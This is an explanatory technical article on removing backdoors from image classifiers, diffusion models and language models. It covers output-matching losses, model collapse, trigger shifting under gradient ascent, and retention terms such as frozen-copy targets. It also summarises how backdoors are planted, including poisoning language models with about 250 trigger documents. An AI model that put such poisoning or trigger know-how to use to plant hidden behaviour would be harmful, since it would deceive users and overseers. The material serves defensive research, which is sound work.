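# Removing backdoors from neural networks by matching outputs: how complete the removal is, and what keeps the model from collapsing

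## What a backdoor is and what it means to remove one

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a neural network give an output an attacker has chosen when the input contains a certain pattern, and behave normally otherwise. The pattern, called the trigger, may be a sticker on a photographed road sign, a phrase in a prompt or a style of writing. The attacker's chosen output is the target output. An input without the trigger is a clean input, and inserting the trigger turns it into a triggered input.

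People who discover a backdoor in a model they have downloaded or bought often want to keep the model, because it performs well on ordinary inputs and a replacement is expensive. One family of repairs trains the model further until it gives the same output whether or not an input contains the trigger. Whether this removes the backdoor depends partly on the training and partly on what "removed" means, and researchers have used the word to mean quite different things.

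### How poisoned training creates a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a road-sign detector that surveys still use as the example of a backdoor. The researchers took U.S. road-sign photographs, added copies with a small yellow square, the trigger, on the sign, and labelled the copied stop signs as speed-limit signs. The detector they trained on this mixture classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. That figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output. On clean photographs the detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained on the untouched data, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have seen nothing wrong. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note to a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign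 with 95% confidence.

The network learns the backdoor through ordinary training, which adjusts its weights until its answers fit the labels, whether or not the labels are correct. Every image with a false label contained the yellow square, so the network could fit the false labels by learning to detect the square, without getting worse at classifying clean signs. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

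An image diffusion model is harder to poison, because it turns random noise into a picture over many small denoising steps and has no labels to falsify. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, therefore changed the training procedure as well as the data. Normal training adds noise to a picture and teaches the model to remove it. For the poisoned examples, they also shifted the noisy picture towards the trigger, so that the model learned to turn noise containing the trigger into the target picture. Their model, trained on photographs of faces, made new faces from plain noise but made a picture of a cat whenever the noise contained the outline of eyeglasses. Attackers poison only a small part of the dataset and train on the rest as usual, so that the model still makes good pictures when the trigger is absent (*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor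 Amplification in Diffusion Models*, 2025).

Language models learn from text that anyone can put on the web, and an attacker may need to supply very little of it to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase but otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

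### Terms that a repair depends on

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data. Like all training, it lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones, by shifting the weights slightly at each step. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored detector on clean Swedish road signs. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a sticker, while a counterpart built from a detector without a backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the sticker was added. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so a loss computed on them hardly depends on the rule that responds to it. A matching loss includes the trigger by penalising any difference between the model's output on a triggered input and its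 output on the clean counterpart.

A model's output depends on the type of model. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, called the output distribution. A language model computes such a distribution over its whole vocabulary for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. An image diffusion model instead outputs an array of numbers at each step, usually an estimate of the noise to remove, and repairs measure the distance between two such arrays.

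For probabilities the usual comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as $Q$ gives little probability to options that $P$ considers likely. Suppose a detector gives a clean stop sign 90% for "stop" and 10% for "speed limit". If the sticker reverses those figures, the divergence is about 1.76; if it only moves them to 80% and 20%, about 0.04. The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters, since swapping them generally changes the result. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, average the divergence over the tokens of a reply to measure how far a repair has moved a language model's answers to clean prompts.

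Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product $BA$ of two narrow matrices. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training an adapter can repair a model or plant a backdoor in it. Kim and colleagues planted most of their backdoors through LoRA and some by training all the weights.

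### Four meanings of "removed"

The weakest standard for a repair is that the known trigger no longer produces the target output. To test this, the defender inserts the trigger into test inputs, counts how many produce the target output, and reports an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. A detector that now mistakes the stickered stop sign for a warning sign also meets this standard, even though its output is still wrong.

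It is more demanding to ask that triggered and clean outputs agree. Kim and colleagues define removal in this way. Write $\theta$ for the weights of the backdoored model, $\theta'$ for those of the repaired one, $x$ for a clean prompt and $\tau(x)$ for the same prompt with the trigger inserted. The repair should then achieve

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

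The right-hand side of both conditions is the backdoored model's own behaviour on the clean prompt, because that is the defender's best record of what the model should do. The outputs must match across the whole distribution, not just on the top answer. If a detector still outputs "stop" when the sticker is present, but a fifth of the probability has moved to "speed limit", it passes the count of target outputs but fails this comparison.

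Even if outputs agree on one trigger, another pattern may still revive the behaviour, so a stricter standard requires that no other input pattern does. In *Elijah*, An, Chou and colleagues (2023) needed only about 20 training updates to stop the attacker's trigger from producing the target picture in diffusion models, but a new search of the repaired model turned up a different trigger that still produced it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) call backdoors in this state "dormant" in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*.

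No network could literally meet this demand, though, because small, carefully computed changes to an image can fool even a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) computed image changes to reactivate the backdoors of repaired classifiers. At first the same changes also worked on a clean classifier, and they had to add a term to their objective to prevent this. A pattern is evidence of a surviving backdoor only if it works on the repaired model and not on one that never had a backdoor.

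In the strictest sense, removing a backdoor means that the repaired weights give no head start in relearning it. The backdoor may fail on every input that anyone tries while the weights still hold most of what it needs. The relearning test consists of training the repaired model briefly on a few poisoned examples and checking whether the backdoor returns faster than a clean model learns it. Min and colleagues found that it did after each of the five existing repairs they tested, whereas a repair of their own design kept the ASR low. A company that keeps the weights fixed on its own servers is mostly exposed to attacks through inputs. If it publishes the weights or keeps training them on unchecked data, a head start is also a danger.

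### The retrained model as the ideal comparison

Both stricter demands require a model that never had the backdoor. The ideal one is the retrained model, which has the same architecture, training procedure and data, minus every poisoned example. Apart from the randomness of training, it responds to a triggered input as the damaged model would have without the attack.

An honestly trained model does not always respond to a triggered input as it does to the clean one. The honestly trained detector of Gu and colleagues averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the yellow square, presumably because a sticker hides part of the sign. Making triggered and clean outputs agree therefore aims at something slightly different from the ideal. The difference does no harm when the trigger is a sticker, but it might when the trigger is made of meaningful words, because adding them to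 a prompt can change the correct answer.

Defenders seldom have a retrained model. Publishers of open-weight models often release them without the training data, and retraining a large model costs more than most users can afford. Even a defender with the data and the money would have to know which examples to leave out, and 250 documents are hard to find in the 260 billion tokens on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model. According to *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), retraining without the identified examples restores accuracy on manipulated inputs only if the developer has identified nearly all the manipulated ones. SSD, a method tested in the same paper that weakens selected weights instead of retraining, did counter a BadNets-style poison when only some of the manipulated examples were identified. Because retraining on a dataset that still contains some poison can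 plant the backdoor again, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) does not treat a naively retrained model as the gold standard in this setting.

Experimenters avoid this difficulty because they plant the backdoors themselves and can train a clean model for comparison. When no clean model is available, Min and colleagues use a substitute they call exact purification, which is the backdoored model fine-tuned on images that carry the attacker's real trigger and the correct labels. It did about as well as a clean model in their relearning test, but they describe it as impractical because it requires the real trigger.

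### What the defender has, and the order of work

The usual assumption is that the defender has the model's weights, a little clean data and no poisoned data. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) adopt it in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, their survey of repairs to image classifiers, including for cases where the attacker controlled the entire training process. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models that write by filling in blanks, arguing that whoever hosts a model can inspect its weights and may have some verified examples from a validation set, but knows neither the trigger nor its effect. An and colleagues require less data from the defender. A backdoored diffusion model still makes good pictures from plain noise, so they have it generate its own clean training data. This repair removed the backdoor as effectively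 as one that used 10% of the real data.

Some studies, such as that of Kim and colleagues, assume the defender already knows the trigger. Kim and colleagues also assume the rule for inserting it is known, and they leave the search for the trigger to other methods. Their results show how well removal works once the trigger has been found, so they are weaker evidence for a reader who has a suspect model but no trigger.

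A repair by matching outputs then proceeds in this order:

1. Obtain a trigger. If nobody knows the attacker's, the defender reconstructs one from the model. Such an inverted trigger may differ from the real one.
2. Train the model until its outputs on triggered inputs match the correct outputs on the clean ones. A frozen copy, which is the backdoored model with its weights fixed, supplies the correct outputs.
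3. Keep the model's abilities during that training by adding retention terms, parts of the objective that preserve its behaviour on clean inputs.
4. Measure what the trigger still does and what the model has lost, on inputs that played no part in the training.
5. Test for dormancy, by searching for other patterns that revive the backdoor and by running the relearning test.

Trying to remove a backdoor more completely can make the model worse at its normal task. When An and colleagues found that a different trigger still produced the target picture, the plausible remedy was to train for longer, but that risked lowering the quality of ordinary pictures. They added the standard diffusion training loss on clean images to preserve that quality.

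## Why matching outputs alone permits a constant answer

With $M_{\theta'}$ for the model under repair and $\tau(x)$, as before, for the clean input $x$ with the trigger inserted, the matching loss is

$$L_{\text{match}}(\theta')=\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|M_{\theta'}(\tau(x))-M_{\theta'}(x)\big\|,$$

the distance between the two outputs, averaged over clean inputs. Repairs of classifiers and language models usually replace the distance with a KL divergence. Squaring the distance makes the algebra simpler and does not change which models have zero loss.

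This formula does not include the correct answer. A road-sign detector that answers "stop" to every picture has a matching loss of zero, because a sticker never changes its answer. More generally, if $M(x)=c$ for all inputs, the difference is $c-c=0$. This failure is called collapse. The loss is also zero for a detector that classifies every stop sign as a speed-limit sign, with or without the sticker, a danger that An and colleagues point out for diffusion models.

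Matching losses that look stronger also permit a constant answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, repair text classifiers with a method called TICU, which sums the KL divergence in both directions between the outputs on a clean text and on its triggered version. If this sum is at most $\epsilon$, a standard inequality limits the change in the probability of any set of answers to $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. With $\epsilon=0.02$, the trigger can change any such probability by at most 10 percentage points. A model that gives the same output for every text satisfies this bound with $\epsilon=0$. TICU therefore also trains on clean texts with their correct labels. Chapagain and colleagues removed the other terms one at a time but always kept the training on labels, so their experiments do not show what matching alone would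 do.

### Where gradient descent ends up

A useless model with zero loss is a problem only if training reaches it. Fine-tuning starts from a model that works on clean inputs, and gradient descent moves its weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Whether the model collapses therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on the loss.

If training could change the two outputs for an input independently, minimizing their squared difference would move them to their midpoint. The triggered output would move towards the correct answer, and the clean output would move equally far towards the attacker's. In a real network, both outputs depend on the same weights, and the result can be worse.

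A made-up model, small enough to solve by hand, illustrates this. It takes a number $x$ and a switch $t$, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and outputs

$$w\,(x+k\,t).$$

The inputs $x$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Training starts at $w=1$ and $k=3$, so the model returns a clean input unchanged and adds 3 to a triggered one. A perfect repair would bring $k$ to 0 and leave $w$ at 1.

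The squared matching loss is $(w(x+k)-wx)^2=w^2k^2$, which is zero if either weight is zero. At the starting values $w=1$ and $k=3$, its slope is $2wk^2=18$ with respect to $w$ and $2w^2k=6$ with respect to $k$. Training therefore initially lowers $w$, which the model needs for its useful output $wx$, three times as fast as it lowers the trigger's weight $k$. With a step size of 0.01, the first step lowers $w$ to 0.82 and $k$ only to 2.94.

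To find the end point, let the steps become infinitely small, a limit called gradient flow. With $s$ for training time,

$$\frac{dw}{ds}=-2wk^2,\qquad \frac{dk}{ds}=-2w^2k .$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2w$ and the second by $2k$ shows that $w^2$ and $k^2$ both fall at the rate $4w^2k^2$, so $w^2-k^2$ stays at its starting value of $1-9=-8$. Since $k^2=w^2+8$ cannot drop below 8, the loss can reach zero only if $w$ does. Training ends at $w=0$ and $k=\sqrt 8\approx 2.83$, where the model outputs 0 for every input. The trigger's weight $k$ has barely fallen from its starting value of 3, so if later training raised $w$ again, the backdoor would return along with the useful behaviour.

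If the backdoor is weaker, with $w=1$ and $k=0.5$ at the start, the conserved difference $w^2-k^2$ is 0.75, and training ends at $k=0$ and $w\approx 0.87$. The trigger then has no effect, but the clean outputs have shrunk by 13%.

Whether the model collapses also depends on how its weights store its behaviour. The same starting model can be written as $ax+bt$, with $a=1$ and $b=3$. The matching loss is then $b^2$, so training lowers $b$ to zero and leaves $a$ unchanged. The first version collapsed because one weight controlled the response to both the input and the trigger. The toy model shows that a good starting model can still collapse, but it does not predict how much a particular repair will degrade a large network. In a large network, some of the neurons that respond to a trigger probably do little else, while others also help process clean inputs.

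### What a fixed target changes

A frozen copy removes the incentive to collapse, because its outputs stay where they are while the model under repair changes. In the toy model the frozen copy returns $x$. Training the model to return $x$ on both the triggered and the clean input gives the loss

$$\underbrace{(w-1)^2+w^2k^2}_{\text{triggered}}+\underbrace{(w-1)^2}_{\text{clean}}=2(w-1)^2+w^2k^2 .$$

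Training can settle only where both slopes are zero. The slope in $k$ is $2w^2k$, so either $w$ or $k$ must be zero. At $w=0$ the slope in $w$ is $-4$, so training increases $w$ again. At $k=0$ the slope in $w$ is zero only when $w=1$, so the only stationary point is the perfect repair, $w=1$ and $k=0$.

The argument against constants does not depend on the toy model. Let $f(x)$ be the frozen copy's output on a clean input and $\bar f$ the average of these outputs. For a model that always answers $c$, the squared error is

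$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-c\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\bar f\|^2+\|\bar f-c\|^2 .$$

The second term is zero when $c$ is the average of the target's outputs. The first term is the variance of those outputs and doesn't depend on $c$, so the loss of a constant answer against a fixed target is at least that variance. In the toy model, the variance is 1 on the triggered inputs and 1 on the clean ones, which adds up to the loss of 2 at $w=0$.

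The same reasoning works for probabilities with the KL divergence. The best constant answer is the average of the frozen copy's output distributions. If the copy is always confident and its answers spread evenly over four classes, that average gives each class a quarter, and the divergence is $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This divergence depends on the data used for the repair. If the copy gives the same answer to 97% of the inputs and one other answer to the rest, the best constant answer has a divergence of only about 0.13 nats. A defender who repairs a detector mostly on pictures of stop signs therefore has a much weaker safeguard than one who uses a balanced set.

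A positive loss proves that a constant answer is not the best solution, but it may still be better than the starting point. In the toy model, the starting loss is 9 and the constant's loss is 2. Gradient flow therefore first lowers $w$ to about 0.2, which nearly destroys the clean outputs, and brings it back to 1 only as $k$ shrinks. Someone who stopped training midway because the trigger had lost most of its effect would have a damaged model.

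The fixed target must cover the clean inputs as well as the triggered ones. A loss that compares only $M_{\theta'}(\tau(x))$ with $f(x)$ does exclude constants, because the triggered outputs have to vary. But it contains no term for the clean outputs, and a network that can detect the trigger can give correct answers when it is present and anything at all when it is absent. The toy model does exactly this once it has a third weight $v$, starting at 0, that acts only on triggered inputs:

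$$w(x+kt)+v\,t\,x .$$

On triggered inputs the loss is $(w+v-1)^2+w^2k^2$. Gradient flow from the same start quickly lowers $w$, which weakens the trigger, and $v$ grows to compensate. Training ends at $w=0$ and $v=1$, where the model gives the correct output on every triggered input but outputs 0 on every clean one. Adding the clean term $(w-1)^2$ again leaves a single stationary point, at $w=1$ and $k=v=0$.

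### Collapse in self-supervised learning

Researchers who train image networks without labels have known about this kind of collapse for years. They make two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and train twin networks to produce the same output for both. Giving the same output for every photograph satisfies this objective perfectly, as it does the matching loss. In a backdoor repair, the trigger takes the place of the cropping and colour changes.

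Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed how fast collapse can happen. Their method, SimSiam, sends both copies through the same network, passes one of the outputs through a small second network, the predictor, and maximises the similarity of the two results. It stops the gradient on the side without the predictor, so each update treats that side's output as fixed. When they removed only this stop, the loss fell almost at once to its lowest possible value, and the outputs no longer varied from image to image. A simple classifier trained on those outputs scored 0.1% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the level of guessing, against 67.7% with the stopped gradient.

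Unlike a frozen copy, a stopped gradient holds the target still for only one update. The target comes from the weights being trained, so it moves at the next update. Chen and He found that accuracy again fell to 0.1% when they kept the stopped gradient but removed the predictor. They explain that, because each side takes a turn as the target in their symmetric loss, stopping the gradient without a predictor halves the full gradient but leaves its direction unchanged. In the toy model, stopping the gradient on the clean side doesn't change the slopes at all. Because $x$ averages to zero, they remain exactly $2wk^2$ and $2w^2k$, and the model collapses as before.

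Researchers are still studying why stopping the gradient works when there is a predictor. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) confirms that it leaves the loss landscape unchanged, so the collapsed solutions still exist, but training follows a different path. In its experiments on handwritten digits, the loss with a stopped gradient levelled off above zero while accuracy stayed high. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) derives a threshold for a related family of methods. The way the altered copies are made and how well the predictor fits its target drive learning, while the predictor's capacity and the statistics of the data pull the outputs towards collapse. The network learns only if the drive towards learning is stronger than the pull towards collapse.

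Another cure is to change the loss so that constant outputs cost something. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, penalise every output dimension whose standard deviation over a batch of images falls below 1:

$$v(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\!\big(0,\;1-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\,\big).$$

Here $z^j$ holds the values of dimension $j$ across the batch, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. Another term discourages the dimensions from all carrying the same information. Bardes and colleagues call it crucial to use the standard deviation instead of the variance, because the slope of the variance goes to zero as the spread of the outputs shrinks, so the penalty would lose its effect as the model approaches collapse.

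Their reasoning holds in the toy model, where the standard deviation of the clean outputs is $w$. Adding a penalty $\mu\max(0,1-w)$ with weight $\mu$ to the matching loss pushes $w$ up with a constant force $\mu$, however small $w$ has become. Given enough time, gradient flow then reaches the perfect repair for any positive $\mu$. The variance version, $\mu\max(0,1-w^2)$, pushes with force $2\mu w$, which shrinks as $w$ does. From the starting point used here, the model still collapses under this version if $\mu$ is below about 5.1.

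In real networks, the two versions of the penalty differ in degree. *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (2026) varied the penalty's weight over five orders of magnitude. Both versions collapsed when the weight was too low, but the version with the variance collapsed at weights 35 to 130 times higher. At the default weight, the two performed equally well.

For a repair, a frozen copy is a better safeguard than either cure, because a variance penalty only requires the outputs to vary. A detector that calls every stop sign a warning sign and vice versa still has plenty of variance. Self-supervised learning relies on such substitutes because it starts from an untrained network, which has no earlier answers to preserve. This difference also limits the comparison, since SimSiam and VICReg collapse from a random start, where a constant output is easy to reach, whereas a backdoored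 model starts with informative outputs. Matching alone might well damage such a model more slowly, or only in part.

### Gradient ascent and trigger shifting

Some repairs, such as gradient ascent, do not compare outputs. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on poisoned examples by raising the loss at each step, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target output. Defenders usually combine it with ordinary training on clean examples.

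The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, shows where the probability goes. Let $z_k$ be the logit of class $k$, $p_k$ its softmax probability and $y^*$ the target class. The loss on a poisoned example is $-\ln p_{y^*}$, and since $\ln p_{y^*}=z_{y^*}-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}}=p_{y^*}-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\neq y^*).$$

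Gradient ascent lowers the target's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that class's current probability. Suppose that, for a stop sign with a sticker, a detector assigns 97% probability to "speed limit", 2% to "warning" and 1% to "stop". Ascent then raises the logit for "warning" twice as fast as the logit for "stop". As the gap widens, "warning" rises faster still, and if the logits can move freely, it ends up with nearly all the probability. The detector then classifies stop signs with the sticker as warning signs. This failure, in which the trigger produces a different wrong output instead of the target, is called trigger shifting.

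Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, named this failure and analysed it for text classifiers. They prove that with only two classes, ascent on one label is the same as ordinary training towards the other. Suppose an attacker has trained a film-review classifier to label any review containing the trigger as positive. The poisoned examples are negative reviews falsely labelled positive, so pushing the classifier towards "negative" on them corrects its answers. But these examples all contain the trigger, so the classifier can learn that the trigger means "negative" and then mislabel positive reviews that contain it. Zhao and colleagues argue that with more classes, the other classes compete for the trigger until it becomes associated with one of them.

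Matching against a frozen copy gives the model under repair a fixed target. Suppose the copy gives class $k$ probability $P_k$ on the clean input, and the model under repair gives it $q_k$ on the triggered one. The derivative of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q)$ with respect to that model's logit $z_k$ is then $q_k-P_k$. Gradient descent therefore raises $z_k$ when $q_k$ is below $P_k$ and lowers it when $q_k$ is above, and the gradient is zero when the two models' outputs agree.

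Gradient ascent has no such point where the updates shrink to zero. As $p_{y^*}$ approaches zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the target's logit approaches $-1$, and the loss grows without limit. The updates therefore do not shrink after the model has forgotten the example, and because they change weights that other answers depend on, the whole model deteriorates. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observed this when they tried to make a language model forget facts about invented authors. On the smallest task, forgetting was best at the sixth update and then got drastically worse, even when they also trained on the facts to be kept. The models ended up repeating words or writing gibberish. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from case to case, and they found no pattern in it.

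Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model under repair gives to the unwanted reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ the probability that the original model gave it. The loss, averaged over the examples to be forgotten, is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

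and its gradient is that of gradient ascent, multiplied for each example by

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}} .$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W=1$. Once the unwanted reply is a hundred times less likely than before, $W$ is about 0.02 if $\beta=1$, but still 0.77 if $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes plain ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that under ascent the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates. Under NPO the drift grows only with the logarithm of that number, so it slows down but never ends.

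NPO uses the original model only to measure how unlikely the unwanted reply has become. It has no term for what should replace that reply, so a backdoor repaired this way can still shift. Zhao and colleagues propose robust gradient ascent, which weakens the ascent as training goes on, still trains on clean examples, and limits how far the model drifts. They report that it removes backdoors and largely avoids shifting. But its forgetting term still only lowers the target's probability and does not specify which class should gain.

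Chapagain and colleagues repaired a language model with 7 billion parameters that classified film reviews. The trigger was an unusual sentence structure, and the target output was "positive". NPO suppressed the target output better than TICU did. After NPO, the model classified 6% of the negative reviews with the trigger as positive, compared with 20% after TICU. But measured against the true labels of all reviews with the trigger, the NPO model averaged 67% accuracy, while the TICU model reached 79%, the same as a model retrained without poison. Since about half of the reviews were positive, the NPO model must have classified roughly 60% of the positive ones as negative, compared with about 21% for TICU. The NPO model's accuracy also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

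In 30 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, TICU came closer than the best rival method to the retrained model's accuracy on triggered inputs. One of its worst results was on a four-way classifier of news topics, where it reached 47%, compared with 79% for the retrained model. Robust gradient ascent did no better. Chapagain and colleagues had to estimate the triggers from examples that an automatic detector flagged as suspicious. They did not measure the accuracy of their estimates, so poor ones may explain some of the failures.

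Gradient ascent sometimes works. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and removed even a backdoor designed to resist repair, as long as the defender had real triggered examples. Longer training undid the benefit. When the trigger was reconstructed from the model, ascent often removed the backdoor but greatly reduced clean accuracy.

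## The terms that keep the model's abilities

A matching loss compares the model under repair only with itself, so a useless model can satisfy it. A retention term adds a comparison with something that training leaves unchanged, such as the outputs of a frozen copy, a set of clean examples or the original weights. Retention terms differ in what they protect, and some need data that a defender may not have.

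### A frozen copy as the target

Let $f(x)$ again be the frozen copy's output on a clean input, and let $D$ be a distance or a KL divergence. The copy can serve as the target for triggered inputs and for clean ones:

$$L_{\text{trig}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,D\big(f(x),\,M_{\theta'}(\tau(x))\big),\qquad L_{\text{keep}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,D\big(f(x),\,M_{\theta'}(x)\big).$$

As the previous section showed, $L_{\text{trig}}$ rules out constant answers on triggered inputs but allows answers on clean inputs to change. $L_{\text{keep}}$ prevents those changes. Because the copy's answers are mostly correct, $L_{\text{trig}}$ also penalises the model if the trigger now produces a different wrong answer.

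With both terms in the objective, the original matching loss is unnecessary. For a distance, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|M_{\theta'}(\tau(x))-M_{\theta'}(x)\|\;\le\;\|M_{\theta'}(\tau(x))-f(x)\|+\|f(x)-M_{\theta'}(x)\|,$$

so if the model stays close to the copy on both inputs, its two outputs are close to each other. The KL divergence does not obey this inequality, but the limit on probability changes from the previous section leads to a similar result. If both divergences are at most 0.02 for some input, the trigger can change the probability of any set of answers by at most 20 percentage points.

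When training starts, the model and its copy are identical, so $L_{\text{keep}}$ and its slope are both zero. The term pushes back only after the clean outputs have moved. Its weight in the objective, usually written $\beta$, affects how far they move first. In the toy model from the previous section, the loss with this weight is

$$(w-1)^2+w^2k^2+\beta\,(w-1)^2 .$$

With $\beta=1$, as in the earlier example, $w$ falls to about 0.2 before it recovers. With $\beta=10$ it falls only to about 0.6, so a defender who stops early loses much less.

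Both terms need clean inputs and the copy's outputs, but no labels. The defender can compute those outputs once and store them, or recompute them from a second model held in memory. A repair that trains only a low-rank adapter avoids the second model, because switching the adapter off restores the original.

The frozen copy's faults carry over into the repaired model. If the backdoor sometimes activates without its trigger, the repair will train the model to do the same. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes UNMASK, a repair that uses both terms, and reports a check for this problem. The backdoored models gave the target output on 0 to 4% of prompts without the trigger, except for one backdoored to comply with harmful requests, which complied with 18% of them without the trigger. The paper attributes this to the model's ordinary behaviour rather than the backdoor,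 but a frozen copy passes on either kind of fault.

### Training on clean data

The task loss is the loss that trained the model in the first place. For a classifier it is the cross-entropy on clean inputs with their correct labels. For an image diffusion model that estimates noise, it is typically

$$L_{\text{task}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\varepsilon}\,\big\|M_{\theta'}(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\big\|^2,$$

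where $x_t$ is a clean picture $x_0$ after the addition of noise $\varepsilon$ up to step $t$. A constant answer does badly here as well, because the labels and the noise vary from example to example.

Verified labels can correct mistakes that a frozen copy would only reproduce. In diffusion models, the task loss has the further advantage of drawing examples from every denoising step. Elijah, the repair by An and colleagues, computes the frozen-copy terms only at the first step, where the input is pure noise, because computing them at later steps would require running the model to obtain the partly denoised inputs. One network performs all the steps, often a thousand of them, and training can damage its performance at later steps without raising either first-step term. The task loss covers those steps too, which is probably why it helps preserve picture quality.

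A defender without clean pictures can use pictures generated by the backdoored model. An and colleagues found that these worked as well as real pictures for removing the backdoor. Picture quality also changed similarly with either kind of data, in models with three combinations of trigger and target picture. However, generated pictures are only as good as the model that makes them, and a classifier cannot generate its own inputs this way.

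The task loss alone does not remove the backdoor. When An and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored diffusion models on only the real pictures, the ASR stayed close to 100%. When they added the frozen-copy terms, the ASR fell to zero within five epochs (passes through the data).

### Penalising changes to the weights

A third safeguard needs no data. It adds the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones to the loss:

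$$L_{\text{dist}}=\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

If a network's weights change little, its outputs also change little, even on inputs the defender never collected. Penalising movement away from the starting weights therefore helps preserve abilities that the clean data don't cover. But the starting weights also contain the backdoor, so the penalty favours keeping it. In the toy model with both frozen-copy terms, $\beta=1$ and a penalty weight of 0.05, training ends at $k\approx0.15$ instead of 0.

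The penalty is also a poor safeguard against collapse. The toy model's matching loss, $w^2k^2$, is zero wherever $w$ or $k$ is zero. From the starting point $w=1$, $k=3$, the nearest model with zero loss is the collapsed one at $w=0$, $k=3$, which is a distance of 1 away. The perfect repair, at $w=1$, $k=0$, is a distance of 3 away. Adding a small distance penalty to the matching loss therefore favours collapse, while adding a large one preserves the backdoor along with everything else. With the weaker backdoor, which starts at $k=0.5$, the perfect repair is nearer than the collapsed model. The penalty therefore needs to be combined with a term that depends on the correct outputs.

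Training only low-rank adapters limits the directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not the size of the change. When Chapagain and colleagues repaired language models with about 7 billion parameters, they trained only roughly 0.3% of them. A model can still collapse with so few trained parameters, because a rank-one adapter on the last layer can raise the logit of a single class for every input, as long as the inputs' internal representations share some direction.

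### Preserving hidden features

*PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) repairs text classifiers without changing any weights. It places a few extra vectors, called soft tokens, in front of every text and trains only those. Soft tokens take the place of words but need not match any word in the vocabulary. The repaired model is the backdoored model with the trained soft tokens permanently attached.

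Training alternates between two steps. The first finds a simulated trigger, also made of soft tokens, that pushes the model towards the target class despite the current prompt. The second adjusts the prompt until the model correctly classifies texts containing that trigger. With only two or four labelled examples, this training can easily distort the model's other answers.

To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues compare the model's features before and after they attach the prompt. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector that the language model computes from a text just before the final classification layers, and let $p\oplus x$ be the text with the prompt in front. The added term is

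$$L_{\text{feat}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi(p\oplus x)\big\|^2 .$$

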